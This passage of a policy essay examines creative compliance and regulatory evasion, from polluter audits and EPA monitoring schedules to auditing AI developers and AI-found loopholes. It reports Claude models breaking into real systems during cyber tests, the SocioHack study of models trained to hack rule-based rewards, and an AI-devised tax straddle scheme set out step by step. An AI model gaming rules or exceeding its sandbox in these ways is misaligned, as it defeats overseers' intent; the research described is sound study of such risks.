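Most of the bunching in Gujarat was falsification rather than creative compliance, because it existed only in the auditors' reports, whereas householders under the window tax really did have nine windows. Across all pollutants, audits under the old rules overstated the share of readings within the limit by 29 percentage points. The new rules cut that overstatement by 23 points, or about 80 per cent. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more pollution under the new ones, so the improvement did not come from hiring better auditors.

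Factories under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's, mainly because they discharged less into water. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of this difference, and limiting their influence reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

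However, the share of readings within the limit hardly changed, probably because the board rarely imposed severe penalties for small violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10 per cent of cases where a factory exceeded a limit by less than half, but in over 70 per cent of cases where a factory exceeded a limit more than tenfold. Once the board could trust the audits, the dirtiest factories therefore had a much stronger reason to clean up than the others.

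The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, although reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began. The researchers think the changes depended on one another. Without repeat readings, for instance, auditors could have taken the higher fee without changing how they worked. The researchers estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 a factory and, much more tentatively, that it brought benefits of $7,300.

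Random assignment does not help if the firm can reward the auditor in another way. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* examines Chinese companies assigned to run cities' air-monitoring stations. Some cities awarded other contracts to the company that ran their monitors, and the researchers found a clear drop in air pollution around the time these contracts were signed. The practice appeared among officials who were still eligible for promotion, but not among those aged 58 or over.

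### Tests on a published schedule

The EPA uses air monitors to decide whether American counties meet its limits on particle pollution. The agency let many sites run their monitors only every sixth day, because that cost $21,000 a year, compared with about $41,000 for daily monitoring. It published the dates a year ahead.

*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) uses satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to estimate particle pollution on the other five days, based on how particles in the air scatter and absorb sunlight. The satellite passed at about 10:30 each morning, and its data covered the country in squares of 10 by 10 kilometres.

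Around the sites on the six-day schedule, particle pollution was 1.6 per cent lower on monitored days, about the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. The gap did not appear around sites that measured every day, and it disappeared when a six-day monitor closed, so weather or ordinary working patterns are an unlikely explanation. The gap exceeded 7 per cent when a county's recent pollution had come close to the limit, and was almost zero after a period of clean air.

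Local governments may have helped cause the gap. In 346 cities and metropolitan areas, they were 10 per cent more likely on monitored days to issue public warnings asking residents to drive less or otherwise cut pollution. Such warnings are lawful and the monitors' readings were accurate, so this fits the definition of creative compliance better than the false audits in Gujarat do. The county meets the standard as the EPA measures it, but residents breathe dirtier air on unmonitored days.

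An average gap of 1.6 per cent is small, but a gap of 7 per cent near the limit could decide whether a county passes, so a predictable test is least reliable when the result matters most. The EPA could have run the monitors on random dates, but chose a fixed cycle because random dates cost more to administer. Monitoring every day removes the problem, just as road tests removed much of the cheating on diesel emissions. But the six-day schedule saved about $12 million a year. According to the EPA Office of Inspector General (2025), intermittent sites still typically run once every three, six or 12 days.

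Unpredictable monitoring dates would not help much if the operator could switch the monitor off. Mu, Rubin and Zou warn in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (2021) that when regulators tolerate missing data, local governments have an incentive to skip measurements on days they expect bad air.

### Treaties with and without sanctions

In 2022, Steven Hoffman and co-authors published the first systematic review and meta-analysis of what treaties achieve. A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies, and this one covered 224 studies of treaties among more than two countries. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman's summary for policymakers, reports that treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security had no measurable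 effect overall.

For those five less successful fields, the researchers compared clauses on complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Only enforcement clauses were associated with better results. These clauses provide for a specific sanction from a court, committee or other legal authority, according to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work*. Trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement clauses.

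This finding is a correlation, and governments may accept sanctions mainly in treaties they already intend to obey. Individual treaties can also succeed without the average showing it, and some had too few good studies to judge. But the finding fits the treaties that worked best against pollution. Ports could detain a tanker that lacked the required equipment, and members of the Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that had not joined.

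The finding also raises doubts about laws that rely on disclosure alone. The comparison with companies is loose, because a government can fine a company without its consent but cannot do that to another state. Disclosure can lead to enforcement, as when promoters had to report tax schemes and officials used the reports to change the law.

### Why a compliance department proves little

Regulators often ask companies to police themselves. In the United States, a company can reduce or escape liability for misconduct by showing that it had an "effective" internal compliance programme, including measures such as codes of conduct, training and internal monitoring. Krawiec's *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003) argues that there is little evidence that these programmes deter misconduct, and that many may be mainly for show.

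Krawiec, a law professor, points out that a company can easily copy the outward signs of a good compliance programme, while a court looking back after a scandal can't easily tell whether it worked. American sentencing guidelines make this harder, because under them failing to prevent an offence does not by itself mean a programme was ineffective. A company that profits from breaking the law can therefore set up a programme, keep breaking the law and face a smaller penalty if caught. Honest companies have to buy the same programmes to protect themselves.

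She does not claim that most managers are insincere or that every form of self-regulation fails. Her evidence is more than 20 years old, but her argument about what courts can observe doesn't depend on the age of that evidence. An outsider can learn very little from the existence of a compliance department unless someone independent can test what it does.

### What a $1 million fine deters

A company that cares only about money will obey a rule if the expected penalty exceeds what it would gain by breaking it:

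chance of a penalty × size of the penalty > gain

Suppose an AI developer would earn an extra $20 million by releasing a model a month early and skipping an assessment it promised in its safety framework. The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

| Chance of a penalty | Expected cost of one maximum fine | Fine needed to match a $20 million gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.1 million | $200 million |
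| 50% | $0.5 million | $40 million |
| 100% | $1 million | $20 million |

Even if the state were certain to catch the developer, the developer would still gain $19 million after paying the fine, so better monitoring alone cannot remove the incentive. The Attorney General could allege several violations, but with a 50 per cent chance of proving each one, it would take 40 for the expected fines to match the gain. SB 53's main duties apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, or about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum fine for one violation is less than a day's revenue.

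Real companies have more to lose than the fine. Customers may leave, staff may resign, and the state may sue under older laws, as California has sued OpenAI. If those losses totalled $50 million, a 50 per cent chance of discovery would make the expected cost $25.5 million, including the fine, and skipping the assessment would no longer pay. SB 53 may therefore deter developers more through publicity than through fines. But publicity works only if outsiders find out what happened, and they currently depend heavily on what the companies show them.

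### Auditors for AI companies

On 3 December 2026 the White House announced deadlines for six companies that had signed its voluntary AI accord in September: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. Each also "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by that date to review its compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The pledges remain voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

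A company can meet most of these deadlines by showing that a team, a contract or a document exists, which is the kind of evidence Krawiec distrusts. Outside auditors could provide more evidence, but each company will hire its own, as factories did under Gujarat's old rules. The auditors won't necessarily falsify anything. Duflo and colleagues note that auditors have better incentives when the market has a few large firms with reputations to protect, but add that recent American history suggests these incentives are not enough without a regulator watching.

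Some AI companies have already let in outside reviewers. METR, which evaluates the risks of AI models, ran a pilot review of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and described it in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR has examined Anthropic's own risk reports most often, under terms that changed considerably in late 2026.

| | October 2026 review | November 2026 reviews |
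|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risk that models act against their developer's intentions | Risk from AI speeding up AI research |
| Evidence | Anthropic's internal risk report only | The private report and extensive other internal data |
| Anthropic's control | Could veto the review or redact any part | Could redact non-public information |
| What Anthropic removed | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |
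| METR's view | Risk probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited | Risk low, but models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold |

The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic could have blocked this criticism but did not. METR's earlier *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, on a report from February, also found that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support its conclusion. Still, a company's right to veto reviews makes the published ones harder to interpret, because the public might not learn of a review the company blocked.

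In mid-October Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk team, and it could not veto publication of their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. METR could also say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material (METR, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026), so readers could see how much they had to take on trust.

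### When the company chooses the evidence

A reviewer who sees only what a company selects can miss a problem even if everyone is honest. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. It had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The company found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts of what the models did.

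That search missed some transcripts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic came across them in August while gathering records for METR, and that they revealed a fourth incident. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. It again used its own model, Claude, to review the 9.2 million that its first scan had flagged.

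METR's involvement therefore helped even before its staff had read the records. But a company that defines the search itself could hide an incident by searching a narrower set of files. Reviewers can guard against this by drawing their own random sample from all the records, much as the engineers in Gujarat repeated readings that the auditors had not chosen.

A company that knew the dates of a review in advance could also postpone its riskiest work until the review was over. METR's pilot covered 16 February to 16 March 2026, and nothing suggests that any of the four companies involved did this.

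The Carnegie Endowment report that Ziosi helped write advises California to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models, so that public bodies can check companies' claims. Finding independent people to do this may be difficult. By the time Carnegie published the report in November 2026, one of its writers had moved to Anthropic and one of its advisers to OpenAI, while another writer had joined the California office that receives incident reports under SB 53. Such moves spread expertise, but also mean that people who check a company may have worked there or hope to work there.

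With so few qualified evaluators, assigning them at random every year might achieve little. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn how a client works, as an evaluator would with an AI developer. A public agency could collect fees from developers, assign each one an evaluator for several years, and pay a second team to repeat some of the evaluator's work without notice. Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over to other industries, so a government would need to test such a system before relying on it.

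### Whistleblowers

Employees can reveal what a company leaves out of the evidence it gives reviewers. They also make evasion more likely to be discovered, without the cost of permanent inspectors. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. It also requires large developers to give these employees a way to raise concerns anonymously inside the company.

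The whistleblower protection in California's AI law covers employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who saw a dangerous test would probably not qualify. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

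California's general whistleblower law protects a wider range of employees than SB 53 does, but mainly when they report what they reasonably believe is illegal. Creative compliance may break no law, so an employee who knows that a company has reworded its framework to avoid an awkward test may have nothing illegal to report. SB 53's protection for reports of danger helps in such a case, but only if the employee's job is covered and the danger is serious enough.

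### The case against intrusive checks

Companies have good reasons to limit what outsiders see. Anthropic said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If a review explained in detail how AI was speeding up a company's research, rivals could copy the methods, which might speed up the development that worries regulators. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that some of the redacted material was hard even to describe without revealing it.

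Giving outsiders access to a developer's systems also increases the security risk, because a spy could recruit them or a hacker could steal their accounts. Anthropic gave METR's staff company hardware and a place to work, which should reduce this risk but cannot remove it.

Harsh enforcement can also discourage companies from looking for problems. Anthropic chose to widen its search after finding the fourth incident. If it had faced a fine for every incident it found, it would have had a reason to stop at 141,000 transcripts. A regulator could reduce this problem by punishing concealment or failure to search more heavily than the incidents.

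The need for secrecy is a much stronger argument against publishing evidence than against showing it to a reviewer. Under its November terms, METR had wide access, but most of the sensitive evidence stayed private. The public then has to trust METR's judgment instead of the company's. A second reviewer could repeat part of the work, as the engineers did in Gujarat, but more outsiders would know the company's secrets.

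## Will AI make loopholes cheaper to find?

Until recently, finding a loophole nearly always meant paying a specialist, and many rules held partly because specialists are expensive. *Hacking the Tax Code*, an essay on security technologist Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, compares tax lawyers and accountants to malicious hackers who search every line of the tax code for flaws.

*Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) reconstructs 36 known American tax schemes from public sources. Each took an expert at least nine hours, in a field where many lawyers charge over $1,000 an hour, so reconstructing a scheme that somebody else had already invented would cost about $9,000. A business that could save $5,000 would not pay for that work. If an AI model could do it for $100, the business might go ahead, provided that carrying out the scheme cost less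 than the remaining $4,900. Cheaper search does not reduce the costs of carrying out a scheme, such as having directors in Bermuda. Fleischer considers those costs the main restraint on avoidance.

### A model that nobody asked for loopholes

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model would find loopholes without being told to look. They built SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated settings, each with rules, a role and a score to maximise. Thirty-two settings use real rules that people had exploited and an authority had later amended. The researchers reopened the loopholes by removing the amendments, which they kept as an answer key. Another 20 settings have invented rules with planted loopholes, and the last 20 retell those 20 in fictional worlds.

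The researchers used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that it becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Each round had five steps:

1. The model read the rules and the scoring method and wrote several plans in plain language. Its instructions did not mention loopholes.
2. A second model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, translated each plan into actions from a list the first model could not see, worked out their effects and gave a score.
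3. A plan that broke an added rule earned nothing. The others earned more the better they scored.
4. Training adjusted the first model towards the better plans.
5. The system turned each successful loophole into a patch, a new rule that closed it, and added the patch to the next round's instructions.

In one setting, an air traveller earned a point for every dollar saved and 50 points for arriving. The trained model recommended "hidden city" tickets, where the traveller buys a cheaper fare to a city beyond the real destination and skips the last flight. It also advised carrying only hand luggage, because the airline would send checked bags to the final city, and not adding frequent flyer accounts to these bookings. The plan matched nine of the ten changes in the answer key.

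The main experiment used Qwen3-30B-A3B, a fairly small open model. The table compares its results with those of three methods that used the same number of attempts without training the model. It covers only the 32 settings based on real rules.

| Method | Known loopholes found | Share of its plans that matched a known loophole |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 90.85% |
| Many attempts at once | 53.75% | 84.34% |
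| Combining and altering earlier plans | 53.44% | 78.73% |
| Repeated attempts, with patches shown | 42.81% | 79.32% |

Training helped, but the untrained model found more than half of the loopholes by trying many times. It therefore already had most of the ability, which anyone who can run the model can use. Training gave no advantage in the settings with planted loopholes. The trained model found about 52 per cent of them in both sets, while the untrained model found 60.6 per cent of those in the fictional worlds by making many attempts at once.

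The usual safeguards did little. The model often refused when the researchers asked it outright for loopholes, but almost never when they asked it to maximise a score. When they asked it to criticise its own plans, it flagged only 37 per cent of the loopholes. Penalties up to 20 times heavier delayed its first success but barely changed the total number of loopholes it found.

Adding patches one after another did not stop the model from finding loopholes either. When the researchers extended training from 10 rounds to 100 in five settings, it was still finding them at the end, although the highest scores mostly came early. Many patches banned the visible form of a plan but not its mechanism, so later plans satisfied the new wording and did much the same thing. The British government had the same problem with bonuses paid in shares and then in wine.

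In a setting based on American drug patents, the patches followed the order of real reforms. An early one matched a 2003 law that limited how often a patent holder could delay a generic competitor, and later ones resembled bills that Congress has not passed. However, the model may have read about these reforms in its training text, and such exposure could inflate the results for all 32 real rules. The planted loopholes are a fairer test of discovery, although the researchers based them on familiar patterns.

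The study also uses a language model as both simulator and judge. The judge agreed with human reviewers on 93 of 100 sampled decisions about whether a plan matched a known loophole. This agreement supports the study's count of matches, but does not show that any plan would work in practice. The simulation reduces each institution to a fixed list of actions and has no court that could interpret a rule by its purpose. Liu and colleagues present their results as evidence of a mechanism rather than a measure of real damage. They did not test the leading commercial models, which would probably be better at searching for loopholes.

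### Machine-readable rules

Some governments want to publish rules as computer code as well as text, so that firms can check automatically whether they comply. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) uses a simulation to examine whether this would also help firms find out how far they can go without breaking a rule. The simulation uses invented numbers and no data on real firms.

Each simulated market has consumers, a regulator and 80 firms, and runs for 240 periods. A firm chooses among seven strategies, from doing more than the rule requires to openly breaking it. It learns by trial and error which ones pay, and it can copy profitable rivals. Consumers respond to price, quality, reputation and the risk they perceive. The regulator audits firms and, in some versions, changes the rule. Every firm has a risk level, and the legal limit starts at 0.58. A firm counts as crowding the line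 if its risk is no more than 0.045 below the limit.

| Rule | Firms crowding the line | Firms breaking the rule | Harm to consumers (index) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous, never updated | 36.7% | 22.3% | 0.175 |
| Machine-readable, never updated | 41.1% | 27.1% | 0.202 |
| Machine-readable, updated after harm or crowding | 40.9% | 22.4% | 0.194 |
| Machine-readable, with anti-gaming design | 38.0% | 21.1% | 0.177 |

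Machine-readable rules raised crowding by about four percentage points. The regulator measured a much larger rise, from 28.1 to 40.3 per cent, because clearer rules also made its measurements more precise. An official who looked only at those measurements would greatly overestimate how much firms had changed their conduct.

Ordinary updating reduced harm a little but left crowding almost unchanged, because firms moved to each new line. The anti-gaming design made audits less predictable and added a review whenever signs of harm appeared, without raising the expected number of audits. Compared with the fixed machine-readable rule, it cut crowding by about three points and harm by 0.025. Most of the reduction in harm came from the review. Without it, harm rose back to 0.197, whereas removing the random element raised harm only to 0.179. The best machine-readable version still did no better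 on harm than the ambiguous rule.

These results depend heavily on He's assumptions. In the model, making a rule machine-readable also lets firms adjust faster and copy one another more easily. When He made the measurements more precise without including those effects, crowding was 37.6 per cent, barely above the level under the ambiguous rule. The simulation therefore shows that clearer rules could increase crowding if they speed up firms' learning, but only data from real firms could show whether they do.

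### Searching tax law for shelters

Blair-Stanek and colleagues also asked two AI models from 2024 to devise tax schemes. For each of their 36 known schemes, they gave the models the relevant legal texts, the taxpayer's circumstances and the goal, but not the steps. An expert gave full marks to 11 of the schemes from OpenAI's o1-preview and 7 of those from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One of o1-preview's appeared to be entirely new. It used a common trust fund, which pools several investors' money, and could work like this for a taxpayer who owns 90 per cent of the fund:

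1. The fund enters a straddle, a pair of contracts on which gains and losses cancel out. One contract gains $1 million and the other loses $1 million.
2. The fund closes the losing contract, and the taxpayer claims $900,000 of the loss.
3. The other investors add money until the taxpayer's share falls to 10 per cent.
4. Later in the same tax year, the fund closes the winning contract, and the taxpayer reports $100,000 of the gain.

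The taxpayer now has a net loss of $800,000 for tax purposes from a pair of contracts that broke even overall. Closing both contracts in the same year avoids Congress's restrictions on straddles. The other investors must report most of the gain, so they would need a reason to take part, such as a low tax rate.

TaxProf Blog's *ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy* (2026) quotes the researchers' later verdict that the scheme is "probably a loser in court and likely a reportable transaction", though they still call it a "wake-up call". To get full marks, a scheme had to work under the texts supplied and make basic commercial sense, but a court can also apply broader doctrines such as economic substance. The researchers also did part of the search themselves by choosing the relevant passages from a very large body of law.

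Models were also unreliable at checking schemes. The researchers changed one step in each of 36 schemes so that it could not work, but newer models from three companies still called between 12 and 20 of them viable. A client would therefore still have to pay an expert to pick out the good ideas, so the cost of finding a usable loophole has fallen less than the cost of getting suggestions.

Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025), in *Can AI expose tax loopholes?*, tried a more mechanical search. They translated selected corporate and tax laws into code and had a program create subsidiaries, move patents and license them in thousands of combinations. If the law treated equivalent businesses equally, all the combinations would leave similar profits after tax. Some left far more, and the program traced these to the Double Irish with its Dutch company. The researchers knew that the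 laws they had chosen contained this scheme, so the test shows only that the method can find a known loophole. They say the main obstacle is translating law into code, because language models still made too many mistakes at it.

*AIs Hacking the Law* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Felix Ringe's account of a more recent test, which went beyond tax and used language models to find a "substantial number" of apparently unrecorded flaws in German law. Ringe published only the flaws that seemed unlikely to cause serious harm if exploited, and acknowledged that courts "absorb most exploits through interpretation".

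### What firms and governments are doing

There seems to be no public record of a firm using a tax shelter that an AI model devised, although a firm that had one would keep it secret. Firms commonly use AI for tax research, most of which has nothing to do with shelters. In Blue J's *2026 AI Tax Research Solution Outlook Report* (2026), 60 per cent of respondents said their firms had adopted AI for tax research, up from 33 per cent a year earlier. However, Blue J sells such software and surveyed a different mix of people each year.

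The problems that professionals report so far come from bad arguments. *AI is creating a new class of tax liability* (Farris, 2026) describes accountants who have to talk clients out of false claims that AI tools have suggested, which are mistakes rather than creative compliance.

Governments have started to use AI to help draft laws, mostly in research projects. Blair-Stanek and colleagues gave all 36 of their schemes to researchers at the IRS and published only five. The TUM Legal Tech Group in Munich, which works with German ministries, has a project on using AI to help draft tax law. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) used language models to turn parts of the American tax code into logical rules, then used a conventional logic program to find contradictions. This was more reliable than using the language models alone.

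Drafters who use such tools could make rules easier to get round. *From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law* (2026) used a language model to list the ambiguities in 20 Greek laws. The model found 312, most often vague terms such as "reasonable timeframe". But McBarnet's interviews showed that vague terms are often harder to get round than exact ones. A drafter who replaced each vague term with a number would give firms more thresholds to stay under.

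### Regulators or the regulated?

Regulators can search a rule for loopholes before anyone can profit from them. *Posting Through the Singularity* (Shapiro, 2026) compares law with software, where Microsoft used a program called a model checker to catch faults in device drivers before release. Liu and colleagues suggest testing draft rules in the same way, with experts verifying the results. Such testing is probably regulators' best opportunity, but it works only on gaps that legislators want to close. Schneier points out in his essay on tax that lobbyists create some gaps deliberately, and California's legislators knowingly narrowed SB 53. Firms can also search any draft that a government publishes for comment.

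Governments can also act after a firm finds a gap, by requiring disclosure, demanding disputed tax upfront and letting courts read a rule for its purpose. They don't need to find the gap first, but the courts need time to hear the cases. According to OECD's *AI-Generated Legal Advice Overwhelms Bavarian Social Courts* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, people relying on AI advice have filed so many unsound claims that they are delaying the work of Bavaria's social courts. Some flaws may also do harm before any court can act. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Legal Zero-Days as a Novel Security Risk for AI Agents*, describes research by Sadler and Sherburn on new legal flaws that have immediate, serious effects and take a long time to fix. Governments often have no court to rely on when the gap is in a treaty.

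Firms have an advantage because they need only one gap. Suppose a draft has five, and a regulator's search finds each with a probability of 61 per cent, about the rate in SocioHack. If the chances are independent, the regulator finds all five about 8 per cent of the time (0.61^5). If the probability for each gap rises to 90 per cent, it finds all five 59 per cent of the time. However, a firm using the same model would tend to miss the same gaps, so the regulator's search would remove many of the gaps the firm could find. The firm gains most if it has a better model or searches for longer.

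AI can also help firms act faster, but it will not shorten consultations or parliamentary votes. BIS took a year to respond to the A800. Updating rules more quickly would be of limited help, because firms in He's simulation adjusted to the new limit when it moved, and the model in SocioHack found ways around the patches. Speed gives firms much less of an advantage when a rule judges the results of their actions as well as their compliance with its wording.

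A firm knows its own contracts, costs and plans, while a regulator has to guess them. In the tax experiments, the researchers supplied these facts, but a government searching its own draft for loopholes would have to imagine thousands of possible taxpayers. However, officials also know things that firms don't. The Jerusalem Post's *Can AI tax agents replace human experience in the tax field?* notes that no AI agent knows the unpublished positions of Israeli tax officials. Tax authorities also see everyone's returns, so they can spot a scheme once several people use it.

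AI could reduce the motive for evasion as well as its cost. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, expect AI systems to take over much of the testing, reporting and monitoring that regulation requires, especially if regulators automate their side too. A firm that can comply cheaply has less reason to look for loopholes. But automation would mainly lower the cost of paperwork, and firms would still gain from releasing a model a month early or selling a banned chip.

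Cheaper searches for loopholes will probably make the most difference to people who could never afford an adviser, since large companies could already pay for one. In the short run, they are likely to favour regulated firms, which profit directly from the gaps they find, while legislators are seldom required to check their drafts for gaps. Governments could reduce that advantage by making such checks a routine part of drafting.

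## How well do past cases predict the evasion of AI rules?

A useful prediction about an AI rule specifies whether anyone will evade its purpose, by which route, how soon, and how much of its effect the rule will lose. "Firms will find a way around it" is hardly a prediction, because almost nothing could prove it wrong. The loss of effect can be a number. If legislators want a rule to cut emissions by 100 tonnes and it cuts them by 45, it has lost 55 per cent of its effect. The loss under Europe's old CO2 test was about that large, since less than half of the reductions it recorded happened on the road.

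Past cases are a good guide to how people will evade AI rules. Householders, navies and chip makers, centuries apart and with little else in common, all stayed just within a published numerical limit. Past cases are a poorer guide to how much of a rule's effect will be lost, because researchers have rarely measured that loss. They are also a poor guide to whether evasion will happen at all.

### Why famous cases give no base rate

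We cannot estimate the base rate of evasion, meaning the share of all similar rules that people evaded, from the window tax, the *Deutschland* and Volkswagen's diesels, because people remember these cases for the evasion. Suppose governments write 1,000 rules and firms defeat 50 of them. If historians write about 40 of those 50 and only 10 of the 950 that worked, 80 per cent of the rules they write about failed, although the true rate is 5 per cent. The record also leaves out evasion that nobody discovered, which may include some of the most successful schemes.

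Counting treaties does not give a rate of evasion. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) cites a study that found 10,189 American treaties and international agreements between 1789 and 1979. It also cites the political scientist Robert Keohane, who searched two centuries of American foreign relations for inconvenient commitments that raised a serious question of whether to comply, and found only 40 of theoretical interest. The second figure is 0.4 per cent of the first, but Keohane was counting dilemmas, and a government that satisfies a treaty's wording while defeating its purpose may never appear to face one.

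Studies that check every member of a group, or a fair sample of it, are more useful. In three such studies, the surveys of tanker equipment, the English trial of sample diesels and the repeat readings in Gujarat, the share that broke the rule ranged from under a tenth to well over half. These rates differ too widely for an average to mean much, so a forecaster has to ask which of these cases a new AI rule most resembles, especially in how much it costs to obey and how easily an outsider can check compliance.

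### Do states mostly keep their promises?

Scholars of international relations have argued about ordinary compliance for decades. Chayes and Chayes, two American lawyers, say that nobody can measure its general level. They ask how one would weigh Iraq's invasions of Iran and Kuwait against its unbroken respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia. They still think it sensible to assume that states tend to comply, because following an existing rule saves officials from deciding afresh, states negotiate treaties that suit their interests, and most governments feel some obligation to keep their word. Simmons, a political scientist who reviewed the research, says that even some leading realists, who think states act mainly on their interests, would admit that compliance is fairly widespread.

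On this view, deliberate violations are rare. Most lapses happen because the wording is unclear, a state lacks the means to do what it promised, or social and economic change takes time. EU members provide a recent example. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 had told the European Commission which office would be their contact point for enforcing the AI Act. Slow administration explains this better than a plan to undermine the law.

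Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, reply that high compliance may only show that states sign treaties that are easy to comply with. They imagine a school board member who compares orchestras that have cut rehearsals by 75 per cent with orchestras that have made no cuts. She hears few mistakes from either group and concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras that rehearse less may have switched to easier pieces. A fair comparison of treaties must likewise allow for their "depth", meaning how far they make states depart from what they would have done anyway.

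Their model shows why depth matters. Two countries with tariffs of 100 per cent agree to reduce them. Each would gain by raising its own tariff again while the other kept to the deal, and the other can respond by suspending the deal for *n* periods. Suppose each suspended period costs the cheat an amount *L*, and each period's delay makes a loss count for 5 per cent less. The deal holds only if

gain from cheating once ≤ *L* × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95ⁿ)

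The sum in brackets is about 1.85 for two periods and never exceeds 19. Deeper tariff cuts increase the gain from cheating faster than they increase *L*, so they need longer punishments. In the researchers' example, two periods are enough to protect a 5 per cent cut, but even permanent suspension cannot protect a cut above about 37 per cent. The exact percentages depend on invented payoffs.

The researchers' historical evidence supports the same conclusion. SALT II, which the two sides largely observed, let the number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 per cent. The Washington naval treaty was far more ambitious and had far more violations. Arms treaties at the end of the Cold War don't fit the theory easily, because they made deep cuts without sanctions. Downs and colleagues answer that the Soviet system was collapsing, so the cuts may not have been as deep as they looked. That is plausible,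 but it also shows that the theory is hard to test, because whenever a state keeps a demanding promise, someone can say that it would have acted that way regardless.

Neither side's compliance rates are much evidence about creative compliance, because a state that obeys only the wording counts as compliant. Chayes and Chayes give an example from the Nixon administration. The main trade agreement of the time banned import quotas, so American lawyers arranged for private Japanese steel producers to limit their exports "voluntarily". This gave American steel makers much the same protection without an official quota.

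The argument about depth still helps explain how companies respond to AI rules. SB 53 mostly requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, which several of them already did, so we would expect them to obey most of it. The disputes arose where a promise might have delayed a release. Export limits required chip makers to give up a large market, and the makers designed chips to fit the limits. Unclear wording cannot explain this, because the limits were exact numbers and clearer rules in 2023 led to another chip just inside them. These are only two cases, and the rules differ in other ways, but the cases fit the argument of Downs and colleagues better than that of Chayes and Chayes.

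### Scoring a forecast about the EU AI Act

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) forecasts in unusual detail how firms might get round the AI Act. It uses Katz's word "avoision" and includes only conduct that would fit the Act's wording, defeat its intent and save the firm money. It sorts this conduct into three tiers, in which a firm tries to stay outside the Act's scope, fit one of its exemptions, or move into a category with lighter duties.

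In the scope tier, a firm might add a "veneer" to an AI system, such as a person who makes the final decision based on the software's advice. The firm can then argue that the system has no autonomy and falls outside the legal definition. People tend to rely too much on such advice, so this may not reduce the risk. A firm could also run its models outside Europe and send only a human decision or the output of ordinary software into the EU.

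The table shows how well the main predictions match conduct that was public by December 2026. A firm may already have tried the conduct described in a prediction marked "Too early".

| Tier | Predicted conduct | Record by December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Human or software veneers | The high-risk duties they would mainly avoid do not apply yet | Too early |
| Scope | Keeping a system out of the EU while profiting there | Meta's terms for Llama 4 come close, but are older than the forecast | Partial hit |
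| Exemptions | Presenting commercial work as research | No ruling on where research ends | Too early |
| Exemptions | Calling a model open source while restricting it | Commission guidance has narrowed the exemption | Too early |
| Categories | Choosing or lowering test results to make a model look weak | Known cases mostly made models look strong | Miss so far |
| Categories | Keeping measured training compute below 10^25 operations | No known case, and outsiders can rarely check | Too early |
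| Categories | Passing a provider's duties to customers | The high-risk duties do not apply yet | Too early |

Meta's terms for Llama 4, published in April 2025, gave no rights to people or companies based in the EU, but let Europeans use products that others had built with the model. This closely resembles the predicted conduct, but it counts as only a partial hit because the terms came out two months before the forecast appeared at a conference, and Meta may have been more concerned about European privacy law.

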